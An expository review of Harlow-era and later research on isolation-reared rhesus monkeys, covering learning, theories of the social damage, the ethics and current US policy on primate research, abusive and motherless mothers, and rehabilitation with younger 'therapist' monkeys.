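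The isolates did surprisingly well on tests of learning. Harlow's group found little evidence of intellectual impairment after any length of total isolation, and extensive further testing reported in 1971 supported this. Gluck and colleagues found in 1973 that partial isolates were nearly as good at learning tasks as control monkeys. The isolates also grew at a normal rate during and after isolation.

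Although their social behavior was damaged, these monkeys developed almost normal general problem-solving ability without company. This rules out the simplest explanation of the social damage, that isolation harms the whole brain and leaves an animal unable to learn anything. A monkey that can master laboratory problems has working senses, remembers what brings rewards, and is motivated enough to keep going, so the damage from isolation was narrower than that.

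The test setting probably helped isolated monkeys do well on learning problems. A monkey usually works on these alone, for food, with no other animal to frighten it. In the playroom, it had no food reward and was with other monkeys that could frighten it. Isolated monkeys may therefore have done better in learning tests than in social ones partly because they were calmer. Without an equally calm social test, it is difficult to know how much this mattered.

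Gluck and Sackett reported in 1976 that isolates had trouble stopping a response once it was established. Sackett thought this might be why their abnormal habits lasted. A monkey that can't stop rocking or clasping itself has little opportunity to interact with a companion, even if it wants to.

Isolation had a different effect on dogs. At McGill University in the 1950s, terriers raised in isolation chambers were poor at solving problems and so excitable that the psychologist Donald Hebb called them permanent screwballs. The dog experiments led to the main rival explanation of the monkeys' behavior.

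### Shock at release or lost development

Fuller and Clark, at the Jackson Laboratories, isolated puppies for three to five months, starting at three or four weeks of age. When the puppies came out, they panicked. Some cowered or froze in odd postures, and others had tantrums and lost control of their bladders. In 1966 Fuller and Clark proposed the emergence trauma hypothesis, which holds that the main harm comes from the sudden increase in stimulation when an animal leaves isolation.

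If the shock of release causes the damage, social development might proceed fairly well in isolation, and the isolate's ordinary motives would be present but hidden by terror. The competing view is that development itself fails because the infant misses experiences it needs to learn from others or for its nervous system to mature. A gentle release should prevent most of the damage if shock is the cause, but very little if the damage is already done.

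The Wisconsin researchers let some isolates get used to the test situation while still living in isolation. McKinney and colleagues reported that these monkeys were generally as socially incompetent as isolates that had not been prepared, and concluded that the emergence explanation is not supportable.

The preparation made the test situation familiar to the isolates, but introducing them to other monkeys would have ended the isolation. An isolate that was calm in the room could still be terrified when another monkey first ran at it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against shock from the unfamiliar place, but much weaker evidence against shock from the unfamiliar monkeys.

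In a related experiment, Mitchell and Clark kept monkeys in the chambers from three to nine months of age. Although these isolates had cloth mothers and were familiar with the test apparatus, they still did worse than controls in sexual, emotional and dominance behavior. Stephens points out that the groups also differed in access to real mothers and age-mates, and in whether they had been separated from age-mates. The result shows that cloth mothers and familiarity with the apparatus weren't enough to make the isolates behave like controls, but it doesn't show that the chamber caused the remaining differences.

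The different lengths of isolation provide better evidence against shock at release as the main cause of the lasting damage. The three-month isolates had the most severe reaction, which killed one of them, but the survivors recovered. The six-month isolates reacted less severely but stayed impaired. The comparison is imperfect because the three-month isolates were also younger and met gentler partners.

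Partial isolation also counts against the hypothesis. The monkeys in wire cages could always see and hear the laboratory, and they became steadily more abnormal while still in their home cages, so this decline was not a reaction to emerging from isolation. But much of their abnormal behavior was staring, circling and self-biting, so this evidence bears more on self-directed behavior than on how the monkeys felt about each other.

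Both views predict that the late isolates would do fairly well, so their results don't help to decide the matter. They had already had six months of development before isolation, which also meant that the world outside the chamber was not new to them.

Stephens reports that the Wisconsin group came to favor a learning explanation, in which isolation deprives a monkey of the chance to learn social behavior but not of the ability. This fits both the learning tests and the later recoveries with younger companions. Missed learning probably explains why the isolates were socially incompetent. Fear and attacks help to explain why ordinary playmates didn't cure them, since an isolate that huddles in a corner can't learn from the monkeys around it, and if they attack, it has more reason to keep huddling.

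The playroom was a poor test of whether isolates cared about company, because it put an inexperienced animal among stronger ones and recorded whether it joined in. An isolate that wanted a companion very much could still refuse to play with a monkey that bites. Harlow's door-opening and puzzle tests would have suited the question better, because the isolate could have controlled the contact.

### Ethics and whether anyone could repeat the work

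The most direct objection to these experiments is the suffering they caused. Stephens's survey of maternal deprivation research covers more than 250 studies, which harmed over 7,000 animals. *Cruel Experiments on Infant Monkeys Still Happen All the Time*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that such suffering is profound and unnecessary and that researchers should stop separating infant monkeys from their mothers. Harlow's manner made the objection easier to make. Rise for Animals, an advocacy group, quotes a 1974 interview in which he said of his monkeys, "I don't have any love for them."

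Critics also question what the animals' suffering achieved. Stephens argues that clinicians such as Bowlby had already established how badly children do without care, so the monkey experiments mostly illustrated a known fact. He found only one direct application of the research, and thought it worked for other reasons. He also suggests that researchers in the 1950s could have studied improvements in care for children already living in bad orphanages.

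The defense of the monkey experiments is that studying children in orphanages couldn't settle what caused their problems. Those children also differ from others in health, nutrition and family background, and no one can assign a baby to isolation at random. McKinney and colleagues valued monkeys because researchers can directly control their social and biological circumstances, which ethics or practicality rules out with people. This defense is strong for the early experiments, which contradicted a leading theory of love, but weaker for the longest isolations. Six months had already devastated the monkeys, and a full year mainly showed that longer isolation could do more damage.

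The more closely a monkey's social needs resemble a child's, the more isolation experiments can reveal about children, but the harder it is to justify isolating the monkey.

In 2026, the US restricts this research mostly through funding and review rather than a general ban on primate work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, no longer issues funding calls exclusively for animal studies. UCSF's *August 14 Update on NIH Animal Research Policy* says the agency will still support such studies if scientists can justify them and show why another method wouldn't work. Rise for Animals objects in *The Loneliest Monkeys in America* (2026) that a laboratory can still comply with federal law while keeping a monkey alone, even one that bites itself until it bleeds.

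The government's plans for primate research are mixed. *Progress Report* (2026), from the anti-vivisection society NAVS, records the cancellation of nearly $28 million in grants for animal testing, but also an NIH infrastructure plan for 2026 to 2030 that treats the national supply of primates as a priority. *FASEB Takes Action to Support National Primate Research Centers* (Cobb, 2026) reports that in December 2025, twenty congressional offices asked NIH to end funding for the centers within three to five years. FASEB, a federation of research societies, opposed the request.

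NIH also explored turning the Oregon center, one of the seven, into a sanctuary, but Action for Primates later reported that this would not happen. In November 2026 all seven were still federally funded. Rise for Animals' *No More Monkey Labs* (2026) estimates that their parent institutions received $248 million for primate research and related work in fiscal 2025. The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026) describes flat budgets and growing political pressure.

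The monkeys and laboratories needed to repeat these experiments still exist, but researchers are unlikely to get approval to rerun the 1965 experiments with larger groups or the twelve-month test with gentler partners.

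## How monkeys raised without mothers treated their own infants

In this research, the way deprived monkeys treated their own infants comes closest to showing whether they could care about another animal, because a rhesus mother feeds, carries and protects an infant that gives her neither food nor protection. The deprived females that Harlow's group impregnated had grown up without mothers, so the group called them "motherless mothers."

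Seay, Alexander and Harlow published the first comparison in 1964, in *Maternal Behavior of Socially Deprived Rhesus Monkeys*, and found that the motherless mothers did badly. Arling and Harlow (1967) repeated it in *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, with a longer observation period and groups balanced for the sex of the infants. Young males play more roughly than young females, so a group with more sons might look more aggressive regardless of how the mothers behaved. The better-controlled study confirmed that females that had lost their mothers at birth and had no early contact with age-mates were clearly worse at basic maternal care than females that had grown up in the wild.

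The infants played less than those of wild-raised mothers, showed less sexual behavior and were unusually aggressive toward age-mates. They did worse in these respects than the infants in the 1964 study, so the effect on the next generation varied even within one laboratory.

Most females raised without mothers completely ignored or abused their first infants, and several killed them, according to Harlow and Suomi (1971) in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*. Ruppenthal and colleagues (1976) later reviewed ten years of records on 50 of these females in *A 10-Year Perspective of Motherless-Mother Monkey Behavior*. Females that had spent time with other young monkeys before adulthood were more likely to be adequate mothers. Sons fared worse than daughters, and mothers tended to do better with later infants than with their first.

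Early companions were not mothers and couldn't have shown a female how to care for an infant, so their benefit must have been more general, such as getting her used to touch or making her less afraid of other monkeys.

Still, companions don't seem to fully replace a normal upbringing. In a breeding colony described in *Multigenerational Social Housing and Group-Rearing Enhance Female Reproductive Success*, peer-reared females living in groups of several generations gave birth as often as group-reared females, but fewer of their infants survived. Poor mothering could explain the deaths, but so could kidnapping by other females.

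Milder deprivation did much less harm. *Maternal behavior of primiparous rhesus monkeys* compared socially housed first-time mothers with others that had lived alone for a limited period. The mothers that had lived alone spent less time nursing and touching their infants, but their mothering was adequate overall, and their infants weighed as much as the other mothers' infants at 6 and 12 months.

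Meier (1965) found that partially isolated monkeys had little trouble breeding, and that all five females allowed to give birth naturally at term responded normally to their newborns. Meier suggested that seeing and hearing other monkeys had protected them, but the caged monkeys at Wisconsin could also see and hear others. Still, if most females raised this way really are inadequate mothers, five normal mothers out of five would be unlikely to occur by luck.

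### Infants that kept trying

The infants of motherless mothers struggled for contact for months. They clung to their mothers' backs and kept trying to reach the belly and breast while the mothers pushed them away.

To the researchers' surprise, the mothers gradually became less brutal and indifferent. From the fourth month onward, mothers whose infants had finally gained close contact punished them less than normal mothers punished theirs, and let them nurse more. Normal mothers become less indulgent as their infants grow up, and a motherless mother that first accepted her infant at four months may have been treating it as a normal mother treats a younger one, so the comparison does not necessarily show that motherless mothers had become better than normal ones.

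Mothers that had come to accept their first infants were also adequate or good mothers to later ones. Most of those that had ignored or abused their first infants throughout a six-month observation period neglected, brutalized or killed their next. The average improvement that Ruppenthal and colleagues found with later births may therefore combine large improvements in some females with little change in others.

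Harlow and Suomi concluded that the infants had inadvertently acted as psychotherapists, and they then tested the idea by housing young isolates with younger companions. The gradual change within each mother supports this conclusion. The difference between mothers is weaker evidence, because the infants' persistence and success were not randomly assigned. A less damaged female might have been easier for her first infant to win over and also kinder to her second, even if the first had taught her nothing. Harlow and Suomi didn't say how many mothers followed each course, and an infant that died early had no chance to change its mother.

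Months of contact with an infant improved how these mothers treated infants but did not make them socially normal in general. Mothers that had learned to accept their infants still showed inappropriate and ineffective sexual behavior.

### A missing motive, a fear or a missing skill

Motherless mothers might have failed because they did not want to care for an infant. They might have wanted to but found an infant's touch frightening or unpleasant. Or they might have been willing but not known how.

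Harlow and Suomi's own explanation is closest to fear. They thought a mother's basic contribution to her infant's social life is teaching it to accept being touched, which they called contact acceptability. A female that was never held would be alarmed when a newborn grabbed her fur, and might throw it off or attack it. If the infant keeps coming back and nothing bad happens, her alarm should fade, much as phobias fade with repeated exposure.

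The mother's loss of fear of her infant's touch explains why acceptance took months and depended on the infant managing to make contact. It also explains why she could accept a second infant much sooner. If the first infant had only worn her down, the second would have had to do the same from the beginning.

Fear explains why some mothers attacked their infants better than it explains why others ignored them. A frightened animal usually avoids or attacks what frightens it, and a mother that ignored her infant may not have been frightened. The indifferent mothers are the ones that most likely lacked a motive to care for their infants. But some of them became attentive too, so if the motive was missing, contact with an infant could still create it in an adult that had grown up alone. Harlow and Suomi wrote of maternal feelings being released, which assumes that the feelings already existed,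 but the observations fit equally well with the infant's contact having produced them.

The mothers' sexual behavior didn't change, which counts against the broadest version of the fear explanation. If they had overcome a general fear of touch, mating should have become easier. Either they lost only their fear of infants, or mating also required skills that an infant couldn't teach them.

Lack of skill contributes to some poor mothering. *Multigenerational Social Housing and Group-Rearing Enhance Female Reproductive Success* cites evidence that peer-reared mothers more often hold their infants upside down or facing outward. Since these mothers do hold their infants, they seem to want contact but lack skill. But lack of skill doesn't explain why a mother would attack her infant or ignore it for months. The skills may also be fairly easy to acquire, since a healthy infant contributes much of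 the effort by clinging and searching for the nipple.

The best explanation for the mothers that improved is therefore that they were afraid and their infants' persistence overcame the fear. The evidence doesn't show whether the mothers that never improved lacked the motive to care for an infant or had a fear too strong for any infant to overcome. A version of Harlow's puzzle test could have helped to distinguish the two, because a mother that pushed her infant away but still undid locks to get it back would have shown that she wanted it.

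Giving birth might have helped the mothers to change, perhaps through hormones, but an infant can also affect a female that isn't its mother. Strongin, Gluck and Frank (1977), in *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey*, housed a 12-year-old female isolate with an infant for 20 weeks. She became 24 times as likely to behave socially. Her self-slapping, self-biting and strange limb movements didn't change, and her other self-directed behavior increased. The study involved only one animal, but it suggests that a monkey can become much more sociable without losing the habits that make isolates look disturbed.

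In mice, living with an experienced mother can restore maternal care that isolation has impaired. Francis-Oliveira, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent social isolation creates a latent vulnerability in maternal care*, isolated females in late adolescence and observed them after they gave birth. A week after the birth, these females nursed and licked their pups less than other mothers did, built worse nests and took longer to retrieve pups that had strayed, though they looked after themselves normally. When isolated females lived with an experienced mother for the first week after birth, their care of their pups returned to normal, even though the researchers removed the companion before testing them.

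The companion might have shown the new mother what to do or reduced her stress. The result is also difficult to apply to motherless monkeys, partly because mice are a different species. In addition, the isolation that disturbed the mice's maternal care was mild and came in late adolescence, after a normal early upbringing, which motherless monkeys had missed from birth.

### Abuse among monkeys that had mothers

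Some monkeys with a normal social life also abuse their infants. Abusive rhesus mothers drag, crush, throw or sit on them, usually only during the infant's first three months. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Determinants of Infant Abuse and Neglect In Group-Living Macaques* reports that mothers in two captive populations abused 5 to 10 percent of the infants born each year and abandoned another 1 to 3 percent soon after birth. The mothers that abandoned infants were young and typically abandoned only their first. Most abusive mothers abused one infant after another, in much the same way each time.

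Abuse also runs in families, mostly among mothers, daughters and sisters, and either genes or upbringing could explain this. *Early experience affects the intergenerational transmission of infant abuse in rhesus monkeys* (Maestripieri, 2005) used cross-fostering to separate the two explanations. Maestripieri's team swapped some newborn females between abusive and nonabusive mothers in a large outdoor colony in Georgia and left others with their own mothers. When the females had their first infants four or five years later, the team observed how they behaved as mothers.

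Science News' *Mother Knows Worst* gives the size of each group and the origins of the females that became abusive:

| Born to | Raised by | Females | Abused their first infant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive mother | Abusive mother | 8 | 5 |
| Nonabusive mother | Abusive mother | 8 | 4 |
| Abusive mother | Nonabusive mother | 6 | 0 |
| Nonabusive mother | Nonabusive mother | 9 | 0 |

Nine of the 16 females raised by abusive mothers became abusive, and none of the other 15 did. If upbringing made no difference, the chance that all nine abusers would be in the first group is less than one in a thousand. Females raised by abusive mothers became abusive about equally often whether or not their biological mothers were abusive.

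Maestripieri concluded that monkeys pass on abuse through early experience, not genetic inheritance. The evidence for experience is strong, but the evidence against any genetic influence is much weaker, because only six females had an abusive birth mother and a nonabusive foster mother. Even if each had a one-in-four chance of becoming abusive, there would be about an 18 percent chance that none of them did. Genes might also matter only in females that were abused as infants, by making them more or less likely to abuse their own infants.

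In *Mechanisms underlying the intergenerational transmission of infant abuse in nonhuman primates*, Maestripieri (2011) reported that abusive mothers were more likely to carry the short form of a gene that affects serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and suggested that genes might play a part in the transmission of abuse after all.

Experience also affects serotonin. Infants whose mothers often rejected them had lower levels of a serotonin breakdown product in their spinal fluid, whether they lived with their own mothers or foster mothers. Among females that had been abused, those that became abusive had lower levels than those that didn't. Low serotonin activity was associated with anxiety and impulsive aggression, so a rough upbringing may leave a female easily upset and prone to lash out at her infant.

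A daughter might also copy her mother's abuse. She was very young when her mother abused her, but females stay in the group they grow up in, and abusive mothers usually abuse their later infants too, so she would have had many chances to watch. The physical style of abuse tends to differ between families, which copying would produce, but inheritance could too. A useful test would be whether a fostered daughter handles her infant in the style of her foster mother or her birth mother.

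A daughter that copies her mother has learned a way of treating infants, so her experience was instructive in a strong sense. A daughter with a disturbed stress system might want to care for her infant but be unable to stay calm enough to do it. Under either mechanism, it matters who raises the infant. All the females in Maestripieri's study had a mother and a large social group, but the abusers' mothers had hurt them.

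Seven of the 16 females with abusive upbringings didn't abuse their first infants, so such an upbringing didn't determine whether a female became abusive. The proportion that repeat abuse appears to be lower in people. Maestripieri cites figures of 20 to 30 percent for abused children who become abusive parents. About 70 percent of abusive parents report being mistreated as children, but that figure leaves out everyone who was abused and didn't become abusive.

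Researchers disagree about how far abuse in monkeys can explain abuse in people. Maestripieri told Science News that abuse may pass between generations in very similar ways in both species. William Mason replied that monkeys' social behavior is rarely analogous to people's.

### Random assignment to foster mothers

Researchers in Georgia later strengthened the design by assigning newborns to foster mothers at random. McCormack, Bramlett and colleagues followed 44 monkeys, half raised by abusive mothers and half by competent ones (*Long-Term Effects of Adverse Maternal Care on Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal (HPA) Axis Function*, 2025). They chose foster mothers from records of how each had treated earlier infants and excluded the most severe abusers for the animals' welfare. Nearly all the infants changed mothers on their first day of life. Observers then watched each pair for 22 hours over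 six months to check that the mothers treated these infants as they had treated earlier ones.

The abused infants were more emotionally reactive in their first six months and had higher cortisol, a stress hormone. At one year, the abused females still had raised cortisol, and abused monkeys of both sexes regulated it poorly. These differences had disappeared by late adolescence. Because assignment was random, the mothers' treatment probably caused the early differences, and the recovery suggests that at least some of the harm fades once the abuse stops.

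Sanchez, Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Alterations of Glucocorticoid Receptor Expression and CD4+ T Cells*, looked for signs of abuse in the blood of 23 adolescents from the same project. In the monkeys with abusive foster mothers, the gene for the receptor that detects cortisol was more active in immune cells, although the cells responded normally to an artificial form of the hormone. These monkeys also had more memory T cells and fewer T cells that had not yet been exposed to an infection, a pattern that resembles an aging immune system. Cortisol in their hair was normal. Eight of the 12 abused monkeys were male, compared with four of the 11 others, and the sample was too small to separate the effects of abuse and sex.

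The 2025 studies show that a mother's treatment can affect her infant's body for years, but neither measured how the monkeys behaved as parents. The 2005 experiment therefore remains the main evidence that abused daughters become abusive mothers. Researchers could test this result again by following the newer monkeys into motherhood, but the test would be small because only eight of the 22 infants with abusive foster mothers were female.

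## Attempts to rehabilitate isolated monkeys

Some motherless mothers improved because their infants kept clinging to them, but only in how they treated infants. Harlow's group then tested whether the right companions could restore the rest of an isolate's social behavior. According to Stephens, the researchers saw isolates as a model of human mental disturbance and were motivated by the hope of finding treatments that would also work on people, not by sympathy for the monkeys.

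The attempts also help to show whether isolation destroys the capacity for social life or leaves it undeveloped or hidden by fear. The right companion might help a great deal if the capacity remains, but no companion should help much if it is gone.

### Treatments that failed or half worked

Contact with normal monkeys was the obvious treatment to try, and it had slightly improved the behavior of six-month isolates, mainly toward each other. Harlow and Suomi describe how pairs of isolates met pairs of normal age-mates daily for eight months. Play between the isolates usually rose from nothing to fairly respectable levels between the fifth and eighth months, and their handling of objects recovered further. The isolates also began to threaten each other but not the normal monkeys, apparently because they had learned that the normal monkeys were dangerous and often attacked them without provocation.

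Later treatments had to do better than this partial recovery, which took no special technique.

Treatments without a willing companion worked less well. One Wisconsin student showed slides of other monkeys to infants still in isolation, with little success. Sackett put withdrawn isolates on an electrified floor, where they could escape the shock only by jumping onto a stool occupied by another monkey. The isolates learned to do this, but Stephens reports that the contact did not make them sociable. Escaping the shock gave them no reason to groom or play with the other monkey.

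Harlow described the monkeys' summer on a zoo island as "group psychotherapy", but the benefits ended when the monkeys returned to the laboratory. Improvement in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a monkey has recovered generally.

Researchers at Davis tried pairing isolates with older partners. In *Pairing preadolescents with infants (Macaca mulatta)*, Brandt and Mitchell (1973) found that preadolescent monkeys directed less social behavior at isolate infants than at normal ones, so the isolates got less social practice. Some isolates seemed to benefit, but the Davis group judged in 1974 that they had gained little of lasting value.

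A cloth surrogate did more for isolates than most of these methods. Harlow and Suomi's group housed four monkeys alone for two weeks after six months of isolation, then gave each a heated cloth surrogate. Within days, the monkeys were holding the surrogates more and more, and their disturbed behavior declined. Two weeks later, the researchers housed the monkeys in pairs, and the animals began almost at once to play, explore and make infantile sexual approaches. But their play was clumsy, some disturbed behavior continued, and after six months they had improved little further.

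The isolates that met normal age-mates took about five months to start playing with each other, while those with surrogates started within weeks. Neither group had anyone to teach it how to play, except for the normal monkeys in the first group, which often attacked the isolates. The most likely reason for the difference is that the surrogates calmed the isolates, while fear delayed simple play in the other group.

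A small drug trial by McKinney and colleagues fits this explanation. Its four monkeys had spent their first year in partial isolation and had also been through traumatic experiments in which they were immobilized or saw others immobilized. At two and a half years old, they started daily doses of chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic. Within four to eight weeks, they huddled, clasped and mouthed themselves much less, and some occasionally played. The researchers could not tell whether the drug had treated something like a psychosis or had just made the monkeys less afraid of each other. Either way, a drug cannot teach a monkey to play, so these monkeys must already have had some ability and inclination to play.

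### The infant therapists

Harlow and Suomi concluded that a good companion for an isolate had to get the isolate used to being touched, without attacking it, and also offer more complicated social behavior for it to respond to. Each of the earlier companions had met only one of these requirements.

| Companion | Gentle contact | Skilled social behavior | Result for isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal age-mates | No, they attacked | Yes | Late, limited play with other isolates |
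| Cloth surrogate, then another isolate | Yes | No | Early but crude play |
| A motherless mother's own infant | Yes | Little | Better mothering only |
| Normal infant three months younger | Yes | Yes, increasing with age | Near-normal play and contact |

Normal rhesus infants of three or four months seemed suited to rehabilitating isolated monkeys. At that age they still cling to other monkeys and are too young to be dangerous, but they are starting to play. The researchers raised four females to serve as therapists. They separated the infants from their mothers at birth, kept them in the nursery for 30 days, and then housed them with simple surrogate mothers and let them play in groups of two or four for two hours a day.

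The four isolates were males that had spent their first six months in total isolation. The researchers then moved all eight monkeys into cages divided into four compartments, one monkey to each. After two weeks of baseline observation, each isolate spent two hours a day, three days a week, with the therapist from the neighboring compartment for a month. Then two isolates and two therapists began to meet in the playroom, and over the next 20 weeks these group sessions gradually replaced many of the sessions in the cages.

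At first, the isolates huddled in a corner, and the therapists came over and clung to them. Within a week in the cages, the isolates were clinging back. Meanwhile, the therapists were learning to play with each other and trying to start games with the isolates, which joined in within two weeks. In the playroom, which was larger and stranger, both steps took about a month. McKinney and colleagues report the same order of events but say the isolates were clinging back in the playroom after two weeks.

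Rocking and repetitive movements had dropped to near-normal levels by the fourth month of therapy, and by the sixth the isolates and therapists did not differ on them. Self-clasping and huddling also returned to normal or nearly normal. At one year of age, the isolates explored, moved about and played about as often as the therapists. Their social contact and play recovered essentially completely in the cages. In the playroom, contact recovered fully, but Harlow and Suomi called the recovery of play only "very satisfactory." The abstract of *Monkey Psychiatrists*, a report on the therapist method, states a little more cautiously that the isolates' disturbed behavior had nearly disappeared within six months.

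The therapist monkeys changed too, and began to clasp themselves slightly more often. Harlow and Suomi suggested that they might have picked this up from the isolates. The therapists' social behavior did not get worse.

### Why clinging might have mattered

Harlow and Suomi thought that an isolate had to accept being touched before it could play, and that the therapist monkeys taught it to do so by clinging to it, as infants had with the motherless mothers. Clinging may also have helped more directly, since an isolate has less opportunity to huddle and clasp itself while an infant is holding on to it.

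Clinging came before play in both settings, which supports this account. But young monkeys normally cling before they play, so the isolates might have been going through the usual stages late. The infants were also younger, smaller and less aggressive than the earlier companions, and all were female. Their play was becoming more complicated each week, which gave the isolates easy games first and harder ones later. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

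In *Development of Dominance and Aggression in Macaques*, Chamove (1982) paired each of 36 young rhesus monkeys from three rearing conditions with one of three kinds of partner for 20 weeks: socially experienced nine-month-olds, partially isolated nine-month-olds or inexperienced three-month-old infants. The monkeys with infant partners were the least aggressive. A learning model of aggression predicted the opposite, because winning fights is known to train animals to fight and infants are easily beaten. The infants were also the least experienced partners, so a companion apparently doesn't need social skill to keep aggression low. But the partners differed in age as well as experience, and Chamove noted that this also changed which monkey in a pair was dominant.

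The one direct application of this research that Stephens could find was a study by Furman and colleagues (1979), which paired socially withdrawn children at a day care center with younger children. The withdrawn children became more sociable, but their problem had been much milder than an isolate's. They played with others less than their classmates did, and their teachers did not describe any of them as emotionally disturbed. They also seem to have improved because they became the leaders, whereas in the monkey experiment the younger animals led. Furman's group acknowledged that it would be easy to overstate the analogy.

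### Rough play without male examples

Young male rhesus monkeys wrestle, roll and pretend to bite. Females more often take turns chasing each other, with little physical contact. The isolates' only socially skilled companions were females, who, according to Harlow and Suomi, played only in the female way. Even so, in the final playroom sessions the isolates played mostly like normal males of their age.

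The isolates could not have learned male play by copying the therapists, and they had never lived with a normal male. The therapists must have supplied something more general that allowed this play to develop, such as the experience of being touched safely or of having a partner that responds.

Two isolates were in the playroom at a time, so two young males that had learned to enjoy contact could have worked out wrestling together. In that case, they still arrived at the typical male style without anyone to show them, but practice with a willing male partner helped. The isolates that met normal age-mates or got cloth surrogates also had each other, and their play stayed unsophisticated, so access to another isolate was not enough by itself.

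Harlow and Suomi gave no figures for how much of the play was rough, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge. They also thought that the isolates had recovered largely, though not entirely, by imitation, and the rough play does not rule out imitation of other behavior. An isolate could have learned from a female how to invite a partner to play, then played in its own way. Because the result concerns a style of play, it also does not show that a monkey's concern for others would develop just as readily without examples.

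### How complete was the recovery?

The isolates clearly improved, going from huddling in corners to playing, and they did much better than the isolates in the earlier treatments. The experiment had no untreated isolates, so the evidence that the monkeys would not have recovered anyway comes from those earlier groups. The differences were large enough to make this comparison reasonable.

Harlow and Suomi made the stronger claim that the recovery was essentially complete. They based it on finding little or no difference between the isolates and the therapist monkeys, but with four animals in each group, a test can easily miss a large difference.

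Suppose that a researcher compares the two groups with an ordinary two-sided t-test at the 5 percent level. The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, called its standard error, is

√(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.71 standard deviations,

where the standard deviation measures how much monkeys within a group vary. Eight animals in two groups leave six degrees of freedom, and the averages must then differ by 2.45 standard errors to count as significant. That is about 1.7 standard deviations. Chance also makes the observed difference larger or smaller than the true one, so for an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.4 standard deviations.

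The test could reliably detect only a very large difference between isolates and normal monkeys. If play scores follow a bell curve, the average isolate would have to play less than about 99 percent of normal monkeys. If it played less than 84 percent of them (a difference of one standard deviation), the test would miss the difference nearly four times out of five. Even if the two groups had identical averages, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from 1.7 standard deviations below normal to 1.7 above. Watching each monkey for more hours would make its score more precise but wouldn't increase the sample size.

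The data are therefore compatible with full recovery and also with a serious remaining deficit.

The comparison group raises further problems. All the isolates were male and all the therapists female, because the laboratory did not have enough animals to balance the groups. Harlow and Suomi acknowledged this, and knew that the sexes play differently. If normal males play more than normal females, isolates that matched the females would still be below normal for their sex. The isolates were also three months older, so at one year they were matching nine-month-olds. The therapists had been raised without mothers, with surrogates and two hours of daily play, so they set a lower standard than monkeys raised by mothers in a group would have. A better test would have compared the treated males with mother-reared males of the same age.

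### Isolates treated after a year, and as adults

Strongin and colleagues count a 1974 paper by Suomi, Harlow and Melinda Novak as a second success in rehabilitating young isolates. A year later, Novak and Harlow got a more surprising result when they extended the method to monkeys that had spent their first twelve months in total isolation. Stephens, who is generally critical of this research, accepts that the treatment succeeded and that Novak's 1979 follow-up supported this finding.

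Monkeys isolated for twelve months recovered with younger companions, which shows that they had kept the capacity for social life. They had appeared to have lost it when they were with normal yearlings, which attacked them.

Adults are harder to treat. Before Strongin's group housed its adult female isolate with an infant, Gomber and Mitchell had kept a 15-year-old male partial isolate with an infant for seven months. He also became sociable toward the infant, but went on biting and slapping himself. Strongin's group published more detailed figures for the female, who had spent her first nine months in total isolation:

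| Share of recorded behavior | Alone, before the infant came | First 4 weeks with the infant | Last 4 weeks with the infant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behavior | Not applicable | 0.7% | 16.6% |
| Self-slapping, self-biting, pacing and similar | 16.1% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Handling or mouthing herself, inactivity and sleep | 31.2% | 1.1% | 12.5% |

Her 24-fold increase in social behavior is less dramatic than it sounds, because it started from almost nothing. But the kind of behavior also changed. In earlier meetings with adults, it had consisted mostly of threats, fearful grimaces and contact that resulted from her panicked attempts to escape. With the infant, she groomed and cuddled it and let it hold her nipple.

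The figures also make the treatment look somewhat better than Strongin's group concluded. They reported no significant change in the monkey's disturbed behavior, but they were testing for change during the 20 weeks with the infant. She had slapped and bitten herself and paced far more when alone, so some of the improvement may have come as soon as the infant arrived, though one week of baseline observation on one monkey is too little to be sure.

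The isolated female behaved much the same way with an unfamiliar six-month-old male as with her infant companion, so she had not just got used to one infant. The researchers then moved her into a large enclosure with six other adult isolates. Her social behavior fell to zero for the first two weeks, and her disturbed behavior rose to 11 percent. She kept avoiding the others over the following months. She seems not to have transferred what she had learned, but the test was hard because the other isolates were aggressive and had poor social skills.

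Living with socially raised monkeys may help isolates even in adulthood. The New Mexico group later housed six adult isolates, with an average age of 11, with six socially raised adults for 20 weeks. The isolates' self-directed behavior declined, and they spent steadily more time in quiet contact with others. In group observations, grooming rose from 1 in 100 observations before the shared housing to 7 in 10 afterward. These changes were not statistically significant, but with only six isolates, a test would miss many real improvements.

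### What lasted

Cummins and Suomi followed up the young isolates in 1976. According to Stephens, they found no sign of regression in either the monkeys treated by infant therapists or those given cloth surrogates, though the surrogate group's recovery was still limited. This was a much better outcome than the one on the zoo island. It also suggests that the therapists had done more than suppress abnormal habits that would return when therapy ended.

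Stress could still bring back disturbed behavior in isolates treated as adults, as it did when the New Mexico female moved to a group. Strongin's group thought that years of repetition had made her habits too strong for an infant to overcome, and that stress made them worse. They recommended treating such habits directly and as early as possible. Young isolates had practiced the same habits for only months when they met their therapists, which may partly explain why the habits disappeared.

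Sexual behavior seems to be the hardest to restore in adults. Missakian (1972), in *Effects of adult social experience on patterns of reproductive activity*, put three severely disturbed adult males into a group of rhesus monkeys. Two attacked themselves less and paced less, but Stephens reports that the males' sexual behavior stayed disoriented. In New Mexico, a group of six adult isolates showed no sexual behavior in 14 weeks together, while a comparison group of seven socially raised monkeys produced two infants. The six isolates were not unusually aggressive or fearful in their stable group, although isolates had been both in earlier short tests with strangers.

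Isolated monkeys may need more than the loss of fear to mate. The males Missakian studied became calmer but still did not mate competently, which suggests that they lacked skills monkeys normally practice in play. Because these males were given company as adults, their failure does not show that isolates treated in infancy would also fail to mate.

### What recovery says about a sensitive period

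The success of infant monkeys as therapists rules out a strict critical period for play and ordinary social contact, and McKinney and colleagues rejected the idea for this reason.

A sensitive period remains likely, because late social experience had to be arranged much more carefully than early experience. Normal infants learn to play among companions that are sometimes rough, whereas isolates needed gentle, persistent younger partners in a cage they already knew. But part of this difference may come from the isolates' situation rather than their age. A normal three-month-old meets other beginners, while an untreated isolate has to start among age-mates that are months ahead of it. Giving an isolate a younger partner removes much of that disadvantage and reduces the apparent effect of age.

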